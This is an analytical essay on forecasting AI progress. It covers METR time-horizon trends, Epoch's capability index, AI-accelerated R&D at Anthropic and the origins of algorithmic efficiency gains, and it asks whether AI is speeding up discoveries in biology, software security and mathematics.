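| Models included | Doubling time (days) | Growth per year | Horizon after one year (hours) | Horizon after two years (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 | 3.6-fold | 19 | 70 |
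| Since 2023 | 130.8 | 6.9-fold | 37 | 255 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 | 17-fold | 93 | about 1,600 |

After two years, the best model would handle just under two working weeks of labour at the slowest rate and about 40 weeks at the fastest.

The longer record includes more models, while the shorter one reflects a real change of pace sooner. But METR's new estimates cover only 14 models, and METR gives no margin of error for the trend since 2024. For the trend since 2023, it gives a doubling time of 107 to 161 days, and that range alone puts the time horizon after one year anywhere from 26 to 57 hours. The starting point is also uncertain, since the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

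A forecaster who picks the starting year after seeing the curve steepen will also tend to overstate the change, so it helps to have an explanation for the steeper trend. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from which attempts succeed. If total training compute grows fourfold a year and the share going to reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 32% in two years, compute for reinforcement learning grows 512-fold over those two years. Once the share stops rising, it can grow only as fast as total training compute, fourfold a year.

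### Tasks that models outgrow

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. For the January update, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and retested some older models. The estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The measured improvement between the two models therefore grew from 26-fold to 61-fold, although neither model had changed. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

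Long tasks matter most for the newest models, but estimates of how long they take people are the least certain. The January collection has 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less.

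In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. A full 20% cut would take Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 256. This hardly matters for a forecast, because horizons that double every 89 days would make up the difference in about a month. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) raises a bigger problem: the results become more sensitive to modelling assumptions as the tasks become too easy for the models.

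METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the update added much longer tasks. Citing the news site The Information, he writes that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about one working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. GPT-6 Astra came out a little over nine months after Opus 4.5. Over that interval, the three January trends give horizons of 14, 24 and 49 hours, so a working week of about 40 hours falls between the two faster trends. This comparison is rough because the tasks had changed again.

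Faisal adds that models still fell short of people on open-ended work that requires judgement. METR's main tasks are self-contained and have answers that are easy to check, whereas most projects that take people months involve collaboration. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this difference is large and growing. He cites OpenAI's data on tasks from its own research, where the horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. One company's tasks over a few months are weak evidence about a growth rate, but they are closer than METR's tasks to the work that many forecasts are about.

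### Epoch's index and a faster year at Anthropic

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reported that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Its later data show growth of 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. A forecaster will therefore see an acceleration if the record starts in 2023, but steady growth if it starts in late 2024.

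METR found a different pattern inside Anthropic. METR's staff examined unpublished data on the company's research and development (R&D) for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the index, its models' scores have grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is the assessment's main result, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

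This estimate also depends on how the data are analyzed. Other reasonable choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster.

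The steady public trend and the acceleration at Anthropic could both be real. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors) that the case for acceleration is stronger when it includes Anthropic's unreleased models, which do not appear in public data. A company can also speed up without moving the frontier faster. If the leading score rises by 15 points a year, a company that starts 10 points behind and catches up in a year gains 25 points, about 1.7 times the frontier's gain.

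To explain either trend, we need to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Epoch's data that a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with about 15 more index points. At that rate, a gain of 15 points a year is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute each year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so better methods would account for the remaining factor of a little over two. However, this conversion is rough, since the pace before April 2024, about 8 points a year, converts to only a 3.4-fold increase, which is less than the growth in compute alone.

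### Taking the algorithms apart

Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, also appears as a smooth trend. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that improvements to language models between 2012 and 2023 made training 22,000 times more efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which improvements were responsible.

The researchers began with ablation experiments, removing one component at a time from a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measuring how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold compared with the older LSTM (long short-term memory) design, whereas multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates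 for better data and two other improvements they did not test raised the total to about 76-fold, still 290 times smaller than the gain they were trying to explain.

Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. At a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, but at a more demanding level it needed 29 times as much. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale. They found no such growth when they compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked four later improvements.

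A second improvement also became more valuable with scale. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any additional compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that the amount of text should grow in proportion to model size. Following the 2020 recommendation wastes little compute when models are small, but more and more as they grow.

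Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to the amount of compute developers used in 2023. Efficiency gains multiply, so they are easiest to compare when expressed as a number of doublings.

| Improvement | Efficiency gain | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of data and model size | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
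| Everything else included | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 11.7 | 100% |

Two changes thus account for 88% of the doublings that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The same two changes account for about 72% of the 14.4 doublings in the original 22,000-fold estimate, of which 2.7 remain unexplained. The original estimate may itself be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting a bias in it could lower it by about a factor of ten, which would make it smaller than the total they reconstructed.

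### One invention, years of measured progress

An invention that becomes more valuable with scale can produce a smooth trend on its own. Suppose a new design initially needs a tenth of the compute that the old one does, and this advantage doubles whenever training compute grows eightfold. Compute grows fourfold a year, so the advantage doubles every 18 months even if nobody invents anything else.

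| Years since the invention | Training compute | Efficiency compared with the old design | Efficiency compared with the new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 40 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 512 | 80 | 1 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 160 | 1 |

There was only one discovery, and every later gain in measured efficiency came from larger training runs. An analyst who compares each model with the old design will still report that algorithms become twice as efficient every 18 months, which looks like a steady stream of discoveries. If compute stopped growing in the third year, the measured efficiency would stay at 40.

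Gundlach and colleagues give a real example from recent Transformers, many of which use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. The efficiency of successively larger models of this kind grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. They are always about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so against that baseline the growth rate is zero. A rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless the analyst names the design used for comparison.

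This makes the growth of compute even more important for forecasting. In the example, fourfold annual growth in compute has the same effect as 6.3-fold growth with a fixed design, because the design also becomes more efficient. If compute only doubled each year, the effect would be the same as 2.5-fold growth with a fixed design.

The smooth trend also contains much less information about how often important advances occur than you might expect from its many data points. If only two advances mattered much between 2012 and 2023, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of such advances runs from about one every 45 years to about one every 18 months.

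The main weakness of this account is how far Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and their fitted curves begin at about a millionth of the compute used for the 2023 estimate. Small errors grow over such a wide range. If an advantage grows as the cube root of compute, a hundred-thousandfold increase in compute multiplies it by 46. If the exponent were a quarter smaller or larger, the multiplier would be 18 or 121. Gundlach and colleagues tested changes of that size and found that the two large improvements still accounted for most of the gain. They also concede that better settings for large LSTMs, which few researchers have looked for, might narrow the gap.

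Cunningham and colleagues say that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This fits poorly with the idea that little happened apart from two big changes. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers can't explain the reduction, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. Better data may have contributed a lot, and the figure includes three years not studied by Gundlach and colleagues. But it suggests that their small experiments missed some important improvements, or that many came after 2023.

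Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed methods suited to large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. This could be another reason the gains depend on compute. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed size, so algorithmic progress might slow less than the past record implies.

Inventions of this kind are also hard to recognise early. In 2017, a test on small models could have shown that the Transformer was several times more efficient than an LSTM, but not that the gain would reach several hundred times at larger scale. A design that will matter greatly in 2030 may already exist but be missing from a count of recent algorithmic breakthroughs, because it looks unremarkable, or even worse than current designs, at the sizes researchers can afford to test.

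### Whether success uses up the next idea

If progress depends on rare new designs, it also depends on how widely researchers search for them. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that each major success draws people towards one approach and leaves fewer ideas to combine into the next success. They examined 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025.

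The unevenness of keyword use in papers can be scored from 0, when all keywords are equally common, to 1, when a single keyword dominates. This score stayed near 0.26 until 2017, when the Transformer was introduced, and then rose to 0.33 within eight years. AI's share of computer-science papers also grew, from 40% to over 55%.

They also report that 54% of researchers' 918,862 moves between subfields were into AI. The other 46% could all have been moves out of AI, so although more researchers entered AI than left it in every year, the difference may have been small.

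To track ideas over time, Lu and colleagues counted nouns in the papers' abstracts. A noun counts as a stable idea once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and it is dropped after three years without meeting that standard. The number of ideas in the count rose after the success of AlexNet in 2012 and again after the Transformer. Each time, it later fell below the ceiling their model had fitted, modestly in the first cycle and severely in the second. The count has begun to bend downwards again since language models took off in 2022, but Lu and colleagues say this period is too short for a definite claim. They found the same cycle after major advances in structural biology.

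Nouns are a crude measure of ideas, because a product name can add a new noun without a new idea, and an important idea can reuse an old word, as the Transformer's central mechanism did with "attention". Lu and colleagues got similar results with noun phrases and with different software for finding nouns, but those checks don't address this problem. The ten-paper standard is also easier to meet when a field publishes more, which may explain some of the rising ceilings.

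The most recent decline is probably smaller than it looks because the data are right-censored. A dead idea can return, and ideas that died recently have had less time to do so. Neural networks were a minority interest for decades before AlexNet, and some of the ideas that now seem dead may also return.

Even if attention has narrowed, the next breakthrough may not be delayed. Researchers concentrate on an approach that works, and doing so may help them improve it faster. Language models began to improve rapidly after attention had started to narrow. To show that concentration does harm, Lu and colleagues would need evidence that periods of narrow attention led to fewer breakthroughs later, and three breakthroughs in one field are too few to show this. Their study gives forecasters a good reason to doubt that ten times as many researchers will explore ten times as many ideas, but no way to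 estimate how long the next new design will take.

### AI as a source of research effort

AI systems could instead speed up the trend by doing more of the research themselves. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence so far. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace was 1.9 times the earlier rate, it would have been about 1.2 times that rate without AI.

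Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says the evidence it saw often had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident in this conclusion.

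In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these estimates as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, research would not necessarily be 12 times as fast, because people who write code faster may still have to wait for experiments to run. METR's companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), says that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

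Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. Better models speed up research, which improves algorithms, which in turn produce better models. The acceleration sustains itself if

a × b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, b is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch's index, and c is the number of index points gained per unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. The value of a is taken to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and c is taken to be 6.5. With these values, the condition holds if each index point raises research effort by more than about 15%.

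Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, which is 9% per point if the gain is spread evenly over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably exaggerated, which would make the true figure even lower, but they expect it to rise as models improve.

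The comparison between 9% and 15% depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list yearly estimates that range from 2.5-fold for large models to tenfold for all improvements combined. If research effort still triples each year, the threshold rises to about 18% with the 2.5-fold estimate and falls to about 7% with the tenfold estimate. With the tenfold estimate, the feedback would already sustain itself, because 9% is above the threshold.

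Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress a good deal. At 9% per point, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56. Each improvement therefore leads to another 56% as large, and together they add up to about 2.3 times the initial improvement. Even if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast because of AI, the company may not have reached a self-sustaining acceleration.

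The effect could also be temporary. Suppose AI can improve the steps that account for half the cost of training, but not the rest. Even if AI made those steps free, the total cost would fall only by half, and progress would then depend on the remaining steps. Experiments could limit progress in this way. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest went to experiments.

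AI may also speed up some kinds of progress much more than others. AI can improve a program more easily when a computer can test each attempt. This could produce rapid gains in programming and mathematics without similar gains in work that is harder to check, including parts of the other sciences. Benchmarks favour work that is easy to check, so benchmark scores could rise faster than AI's general usefulness.

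### How past forecasts have done

Forecasters have often underestimated benchmark scores. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster now at METR says their predictions for software engineering looked much too conservative only a month after they made them. The trend from 2019 to 2025 had implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. If Faisal's report is accurate, GPT-6 Astra reached about twice that months before that date.

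Predictions of acceleration also seem too low so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study that asked about growth in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Experts gave a median probability of 20% that this growth would speed up threefold by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. METR's estimate of a doubling at one company does not settle that question, but it came early in the forecast period. Zvi says the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year.

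Forecasts about real work may have erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. Zvi considers METR's finding several months ahead of that scenario, based on the speed of research at Anthropic. Naam says AI is falling far behind it, based on the length of real tasks at OpenAI that models complete 80% of the time. Both could be right, so a forecaster judging the scenario's accuracy has to decide which measure matters.

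Long-range forecasts have changed a lot before anyone could check them against outcomes. In the most recent large survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median expert expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues also found that forecasts on sites such as Metaculus, where the public predicts future events, had moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025. By July 2026, the Metaculus date for its "first general AI system" was October 2032, roughly two years later than that.

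Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell how well calibrated forecasters are. Those forecasts are also less independent than they seem. An expert who underestimated ten benchmarks in the same year may have made one mistake, about how fast models would improve that year, in which case the ten forecasts are little more informative than one. Raising every new forecast by the size of the past error would assume that experts will underestimate progress by the same amount over the next few years.

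## Discoveries made with AI, and forecasts of a tenfold rate

If AI systems become ten times better by some measure, other sciences will not necessarily advance ten times faster. Two well-known forecasts do predict a roughly tenfold speed-up, and both depend on claims about how people made past discoveries. Dario Amodei starts from the number of major discoveries in biology, while the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse start from the amount of research effort.

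### One major discovery a year

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks what could happen in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks that take weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It would act as a virtual biologist, designing and directing experiments as well as analysing data.

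He estimates that biologists make perhaps one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries arguably account for more than half of the field's progress. Many are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing and CRISPR. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

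A tenfold rate of major discoveries does not guarantee a tenfold rate of progress overall, because major discoveries account for only part of that progress. If they account for half, and the other half continues at its current rate, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast.

| What happens to the other half | Overall speed-up | Years of progress in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| It follows from major discoveries and also speeds up tenfold | 10-fold | 100 |
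| It continues separately at its old pace | 5.5-fold | 55 |
| It is a later stage that every discovery must pass through, and takes as long as before | 1.8-fold | 18 |

Amodei means the first row, since he thinks most other progress in biology and medicine follows from the major discoveries. The second row would barely fit his forecast, and the third would not fit it.

The reason major discoveries were not more frequent matters most here. Amodei thinks the main constraint was a shortage of talented, creative researchers. The figure of one discovery a year matters much less, because a tenfold increase is the same speed-up whether the old rate was one a year or one every three years.

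One of Amodei's reasons is that very few researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make several. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, McCarty puts the number of US life-science researchers at more than 500,000. If 30 discoveries were assigned to these researchers at random, the chance that anyone would make two of them is below 0.1%. The repeat discoverers must therefore have had some advantage. It may have been skill, but early success also brings money, equipment and good students, and AI could not supply all of these.

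Amodei also argues that people could have made many of the discoveries years earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. This is good evidence that some opportunities go unnoticed for a long time, but weaker evidence that thinking alone would have been enough, because biologists spent some of those years doing experiments to find out how the system worked.

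His other reasons are that successful projects were often small and poorly supported, and that most major discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. He suspects that hundreds remain to be made, and ten a year would use up only a hundred in a decade. But a list of past discoveries includes only the opportunities that somebody noticed, so it can't show how many others remain.

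### Experiments that take time

The limits Amodei describes come mostly from the physical world. Experiments on cells can take days or weeks, those on animals months, and those on people years. Biologists often lack clean data, and clinical trials add delay. For these reasons he doubts that AI could produce 100 years of progress in one year. He expects trials to be less of an obstacle for treatments that work very well, and points out that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months.

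He also expects researchers to run many projects at once. This can raise the rate of discovery even if no project finishes sooner, but the extra discoveries will not appear until the first new projects finish. Suppose a field has always started one successful project a year, and AI suddenly raises this to ten.

| Time each project takes | Major discoveries in the first ten years |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 82 |
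| 5 years | 55 |
| 8 years | 28 |

Without AI, the field would make 10 discoveries in the first decade. With AI, it eventually makes ten a year in every row, but the speed-up over the first decade ranges from less than threefold to more than eightfold. Forecasters who accept the tenfold rate therefore still need to know how long a typical project takes.

Ten times as many projects would also need roughly ten times as much laboratory work, unless AI greatly improved the choice of experiments. McCarty thinks slow experiments are probably the greatest bottleneck in biology. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a basic step in molecular biology, takes up to a week. The price of making one unit of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to about $0.10, but stopped falling around 2020.

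Biologists also struggle to predict what cells will do. They can't reliably tell whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in a common bacterium. When researchers deleted an important gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed normal. Another laboratory spent six months tracing a project's repeated failures to a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket. A very intelligent system might have suspected the gasket sooner, but only if it could detect the residue.

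McCarty and Amodei largely agree about what slows biology down but differ about what has to happen first. McCarty thinks biologists need faster experiments and better data before they can build powerful models of cells, while Amodei expects AI to help invent the faster experiments. The history of genome sequencing is consistent with both views. New inventions cut the price of sequencing a human genome from $100 million to $700, which suggests that more inventiveness would help, but the drop took twenty years.

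Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* raises a different objection, arguing that current AI predicts well within existing theories but is not set up to replace them. A system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted the results perfectly without leading anyone to radio. This objection is weaker against Amodei's forecast than it would be against one about physics, since most of his examples are tools. But his list also includes the germ theory of disease, a new way of thinking.

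### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, do not count discoveries at all. They use an equation from growth economics that relates technological progress to research effort:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. They follow Bloom and colleagues in setting λ to 0.75 and β to 2.4. With these values, doubling research effort makes progress only 68% faster, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Each 1% improvement in technology slows further progress by about 2.4%, because the easier improvements are gone. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year.

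The table shows what the equation implies if effort starts to grow faster and keeps growing at a steady percentage rate for ten years.

| Increase in research effort over the decade | Years of progress at the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 20 |
| 100-fold | 43 |
| 1,000-fold | 81 |
| 10,000-fold | 126 |
| 10 million-fold | 280 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade would take at least a 600-fold increase in research effort. The table's assumption of steady growth raises the requirement to about 2,700-fold. They expect effort to grow by far more than either figure. By their estimate, the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow AI research effort to grow about 25-fold a year. Even in their conservative scenario, effort grows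 fivefold a year in the decade after AI matches the total contribution of human researchers, or about ten-million-fold over the decade.

Returns diminish so steeply that critics gain little by arguing that AI research effort will grow more slowly than this. Even if it grew a thousand times less over the decade, the equation would still give more than a century of progress. Critics would do much better to ask whether AI research effort would have the same effect as past research effort.

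The values come from a period when research effort grew only a little over 20-fold, and Bloom and colleagues counted spending on equipment as part of that effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the relationship to a ten-million-fold increase in thinking, without a matching increase in anything else.

They recognise this problem and discuss experiments, drug trials and equipment at some length. To allow for it, they assume that a century of progress in a decade would take ten times as much extra thinking as their equation suggests. That factor of ten is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on how well thinking can replace laboratory work. Suppose effective effort grows only as the square root of the amount of thinking. A ten-million-fold increase in thinking then raises effective effort about 3,200-fold, which still gives just over a century of progress in a decade. But if research needs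 thinking and laboratory work in fixed proportions, progress can speed up only as fast as laboratories expand. We can't tell from the historical record which assumption is closer to the truth, because the number of researchers and the amount of equipment grew together.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that total progress can rise quickly even if some fields stand still, because mathematics, computer science and work that relies on simulation could make up for slow progress in medicine or particle physics. This is a fair defence of a forecast about average progress, but it doesn't help predict when a treatment for Alzheimer's disease will arrive. Patients might also benefit too little from rapid progress in mathematics to make up for slow progress in medicine.

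One argument for a tenfold acceleration is that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In the survey of AI researchers behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent gave roughly even odds that this argument was broadly correct. The median respondent also put the chance of explosive progress at 20% within two years of human-level AI and 80% within thirty. These answers have barely changed since 2016, but nobody can yet check them against what happens.

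### More papers without more progress

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to increase the number of papers without a matching increase in progress. They write that the number of papers grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015 while progress stayed constant or slowed. They compare AI to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay. Scientists can read only so many papers, universities reward them for publishing more, and few reviewers check the software behind a result. In earlier work, they had identified over 600 papers in 30 fields affected by errors in how machine learning was used.

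Their evidence about past progress comes mainly from disruption scores, Nobel-winning discoveries and research productivity. This evidence is much stronger for a decline in progress per paper or per researcher than for a decline in total progress. A forecaster can accept that papers are a poor measure of progress and still expect more discoveries.

Kapoor and Narayanan also write about systems like the language models of July 2025, whereas Amodei, MacAskill and Moorhouse have much more capable systems in mind. An AI that could read every new paper and rerun its code might remove some of the bottlenecks that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. Their essay is therefore relevant to the years before such systems arrive, and to any later period when people still have to decide which results to trust, but it is not a direct reply to the tenfold forecasts.

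Early data fit their concern. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, analysed papers on arXiv, a site where researchers share work before journals review it. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the number of papers has grown fastest in the AI category, and mentions of language models there have increased sharply. Individual papers do not seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems, and mathematical papers do not contain fewer errors. Output per author has risen, but mostly because papers have more co-authors. Brand infers that language models' biggest effect on open academic research so far may be to increase research about language models.

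Some AI leaders measure AI's output in human working time instead of counting papers, but this can be just as misleading. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes Demis Hassabis, who described AlphaFold's work as equivalent to "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". That is about five years for each of the 200 million protein structures it has predicted. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experiments would have taken 300 billion hours, or roughly 150 million years of full-time work. Neither figure measures scientific progress, because without AlphaFold biologists would have worked out only the few structures that seemed most useful.

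### A surge in software vulnerabilities

Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR took a more direct approach in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), using public records from computer security, mathematics and algorithms to check whether discoveries have become more frequent. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and the researchers warn that mistakes probably remain. They looked mainly at the total number of discoveries instead of the number credited to AI. This is sensible because the number credited to AI could rise from zero even if AI only made discoveries that people would have made anyway.

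The sharpest increase is in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. The table compares the pace in 2026 with all of 2025.

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Credited to AI in 2026 | Pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18 | 11 times |
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 | 2.8 times |
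| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 | 2.5 times |

The rate at which flaws are found in OpenSSL has already risen tenfold. In cURL, even the number of flaws rated above low severity rose from 2 in 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026. Across all the records, though, METR found that serious flaws increased less than minor ones.

The security company VulnCheck found that 45% more vulnerabilities became public in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but the number known to have been exploited rose by only 10%. Many of the new discoveries may matter little. The recent exploitation figure is also incomplete, because attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after it becomes public. Even the final figure could stay low if companies fixed the flaws before anyone attacked them, in which case the discoveries were useful.

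Even a real surge might not last, because old software contains a limited stock of undiscovered flaws. Suppose a program has 200 of them, programmers add 10 a year, and people used to find 10 a year. If AI then finds half of the remaining flaws each year, it finds 100 in the first year, 55 in the second and about 33 in the third. The rate starts at ten times its old level and eventually falls back to about 10 a year. The major biological discoveries that Amodei thinks are waiting could run out in the same way, though more slowly if there are hundreds and each one leads to others.

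### Problems that mathematicians chose in advance

Lists of open problems avoid some of the difficulties of counting discoveries, because mathematicians decided which questions mattered before anyone answered them. The mathematician Ben Green has circulated a list of 100 since 2018. METR counted 13 solutions between 2019 and 2025, and three more in about the first eight months of 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro contributed to one of those three and OpenAI's Astra to another, which settled half of a two-part problem.

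At the old rate, one would expect about 1.2 solutions in eight months. If solutions arrive at random, the chance of three or more is about 0.13, or about 0.16 after allowing for uncertainty in the old rate. If the half-solved problem doesn't count, only two solutions remain, and the chance of two or more is 0.35. The list is therefore weak evidence of faster progress.

It gives stronger evidence against a tenfold rate over those months. Such a rate would have produced about 12 solutions on average, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would be about 0.2%. This only tests the average rate over the whole period, so it doesn't rule out a sharp rise near the end, when better models were available. The remaining problems may also be harder than those already solved.

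Other lists are even less informative. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems has been solved since 2000. The Open Problems Project, a list of problems in computational geometry, shows no acceleration and no solutions credited to AI. One of the 18 problems that the mathematician Stephen Smale listed in 1998 was resolved in 2026, when Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. That result is notable, but a single event is weak evidence about a rate.

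The much longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős shows an apparent surge in solutions, many of them credited to AI, but the dates are unreliable. Thomas Bloom, who maintains one of the main lists, warns that a problem's status on his site may change weeks or decades after it was solved. METR instead used the publication years of the papers he cites, and found an earlier rise in 2024 that it could not explain.

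The number of mathematical papers is also rising fast. Monthly arXiv submissions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. These counts don't measure how many of the papers contain important results.

OpenAI's release of mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 raises the same difficulty. If a manuscript includes a proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Otherwise, experts have to read the argument and may need months to find an error. Neither check shows how important a result is. The number of manuscripts that solve problems already on lists like Green's would be much better evidence of acceleration than the total number released.

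### Why algorithm records have not sped up

METR found no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithmic performance. In a contest to train a small image-recognition model as quickly as possible, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before. The chess program Stockfish has kept improving at about its usual pace, and none of its gains in playing strength came from AI. Gurobi, a program for solving planning problems, became about 13% faster with its 2024 release but only 0.6% faster with its 2025 release.

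The lack of acceleration in algorithms is surprising, because new algorithms are easy to check. Ease of checking helps explain AI's success with vulnerabilities and some mathematical problems, but the contrast with algorithms shows that it can't be the whole explanation.

Part of the difference may come from what counts as a discovery. A vulnerability counts if nobody has reported it before, while a new algorithm counts only if it beats the best one so far. If every attempt at a record is equally likely to be the best, a thousand attempts will set about 7.5 records on average, and ten thousand will set only about 9.8. But ten times as much searching could find nearly ten times as many vulnerabilities, as long as plenty remain.

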